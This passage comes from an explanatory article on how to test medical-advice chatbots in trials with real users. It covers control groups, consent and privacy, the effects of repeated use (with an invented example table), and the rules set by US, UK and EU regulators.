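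Improving the written cases can help too. Ilicki and colleagues built theirs from real triage errors, which makes them harder than textbook cases. Hua and colleagues keep about half of their test messages out of the public release, so developers can't easily train on them, as they could on the 2015 vignettes. Both approaches test the advice better, but neither involves observing users.

### The control group, consent and privacy

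Nobody knows yet whether the chatbot saves more people than it harms, so including a control group isn't clearly unethical. The control group wouldn't lose anything either. In the Berlin trial, patients in both groups could still search the internet or use a symptom checker on their own phones. A harm trial would have to allow the same, and some of the control group would use another chatbot. This would shrink the difference between the groups, but the comparison would still be useful because it would measure what offering this chatbot adds to what people already have.

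Companies also release new versions to millions of users without a control group. If they gave each new version to a random half of users first, they would expose fewer people to its errors and learn more than by releasing it to everyone at once.

The harder ethical problem is what to do when a transcript shows an emergency in progress. If a doctor intervenes every time, as the AMIE supervisors could, the trial can't measure what happens without a doctor. But without intervention, someone the researchers could have helped may die. One compromise is to show both groups the same automatic warning when their first form reports any of a short list of unmistakable dangers, such as an overdose. An independent committee could also check the results at set points and stop the trial if one group did clearly worse. The warning would make the trial less like ordinary use, but that seems acceptable.

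Linking chats to medical records creates a very sensitive dataset. For the AMIE study, hospital staff removed identifying details from each transcript by hand before Google received it, which wouldn't be practical for 90,000 people. The Berlin researchers replaced names with codes and stored identifying data on the hospital's own servers. In a larger trial, an independent body could link the chats to the records in a secure system, without showing the records to the company or patients' names to the researchers.

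People also have to agree to all this, and those who agree may not be typical. In ESSENCE, for example, people who planned to stay at home were less likely to share their data. Asking for consent to the record link before giving the advice would at least keep the advice from influencing who agrees.

### Effects that change with repeated use

A trial that follows one conversation per person may not predict what happens after a year of use. People may come to trust a chatbot too much, start to ignore its warnings, or learn when it is reliable. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials in which software helped people make decisions, and only 51 of them dealt with such changes.

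Wang and Baiocchi separate four effects. An example with invented figures shows the share of emergencies that four groups miss in the sixth month of a trial.

| Access to the chatbot | Emergencies missed in month six |
|---|---|
| Never | 20% |
| For the first time in month six | 14% |
| Since month one | 17% |
| From month one to month five, then withdrawn | 23% |

The immediate effect compares first-time users with people who never had the chatbot, and in this example it is a fall of 6 points. The habituation effect compares long-term users with first-time users and is a rise of 3 points. Most trials try to estimate the global effect, which is the sum of these two, a fall of 3 points. The skilling effect compares people who have lost access with those who never had it. Here it is a rise of 3 points, which would mean that people had become worse at judging symptoms themselves.

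A trial that measured only the global effect would correctly report a benefit but miss that half of the initial benefit had disappeared. To estimate all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some people the tool throughout and others not at all, while further groups start or stop using it at different times. Randomly switching the tool on and off for each decision is a poor alternative, because what people learned from earlier advice affects the decisions they make without the tool.

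Wang and Baiocchi's method assumes a tool that doesn't change during the trial and gives a single recommendation, for example to a doctor. Chatbots break both assumptions, though Wang and Baiocchi argue that the same concepts apply. Researchers would have to record which version of the model each person used and, if possible, keep the old version running for some participants. They would also need far more people, because few users have an emergency in six months. It may be more practical to measure habituation through common decisions, such as whether users still check the chatbot's advice elsewhere.

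Patients also use more than one product. One of the 25 patients Cao and colleagues followed, a woman with a perforated eardrum, used eight chatbots and made 13 medical visits. A trial in a single app would record only part of what shaped her decisions, so researchers should ask about other tools in the follow-up survey.

### What regulators require

In 2025, neither the United States, the United Kingdom nor the European Union required a trial of what users do after receiving advice, and all three have been revising their rules since. The requirements depend largely on the developer's stated purpose. A general chatbot whose maker says it is not for diagnosis or treatment may fall outside the rules for medical devices and need no clinical evidence. US law exempts some decision-support software from those rules, but only software for health professionals. For apps used by the public, the Food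 and Drug Administration's policy was not to enforce device requirements if the app turned a checklist of symptoms into possible conditions and advice on when to see a doctor. The EU's Medical Device Regulation generally puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. An outside body must review the developer's clinical evaluation, which can rely on accuracy studies and published literature, and the developer must monitor safety after launch. In Great Britain, older rules let developers certify much of the lower-risk software themselves. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence asks for proof of benefit in practice in its evidence standards, but these guide health service buyers and don't bind companies that sell directly to the public.
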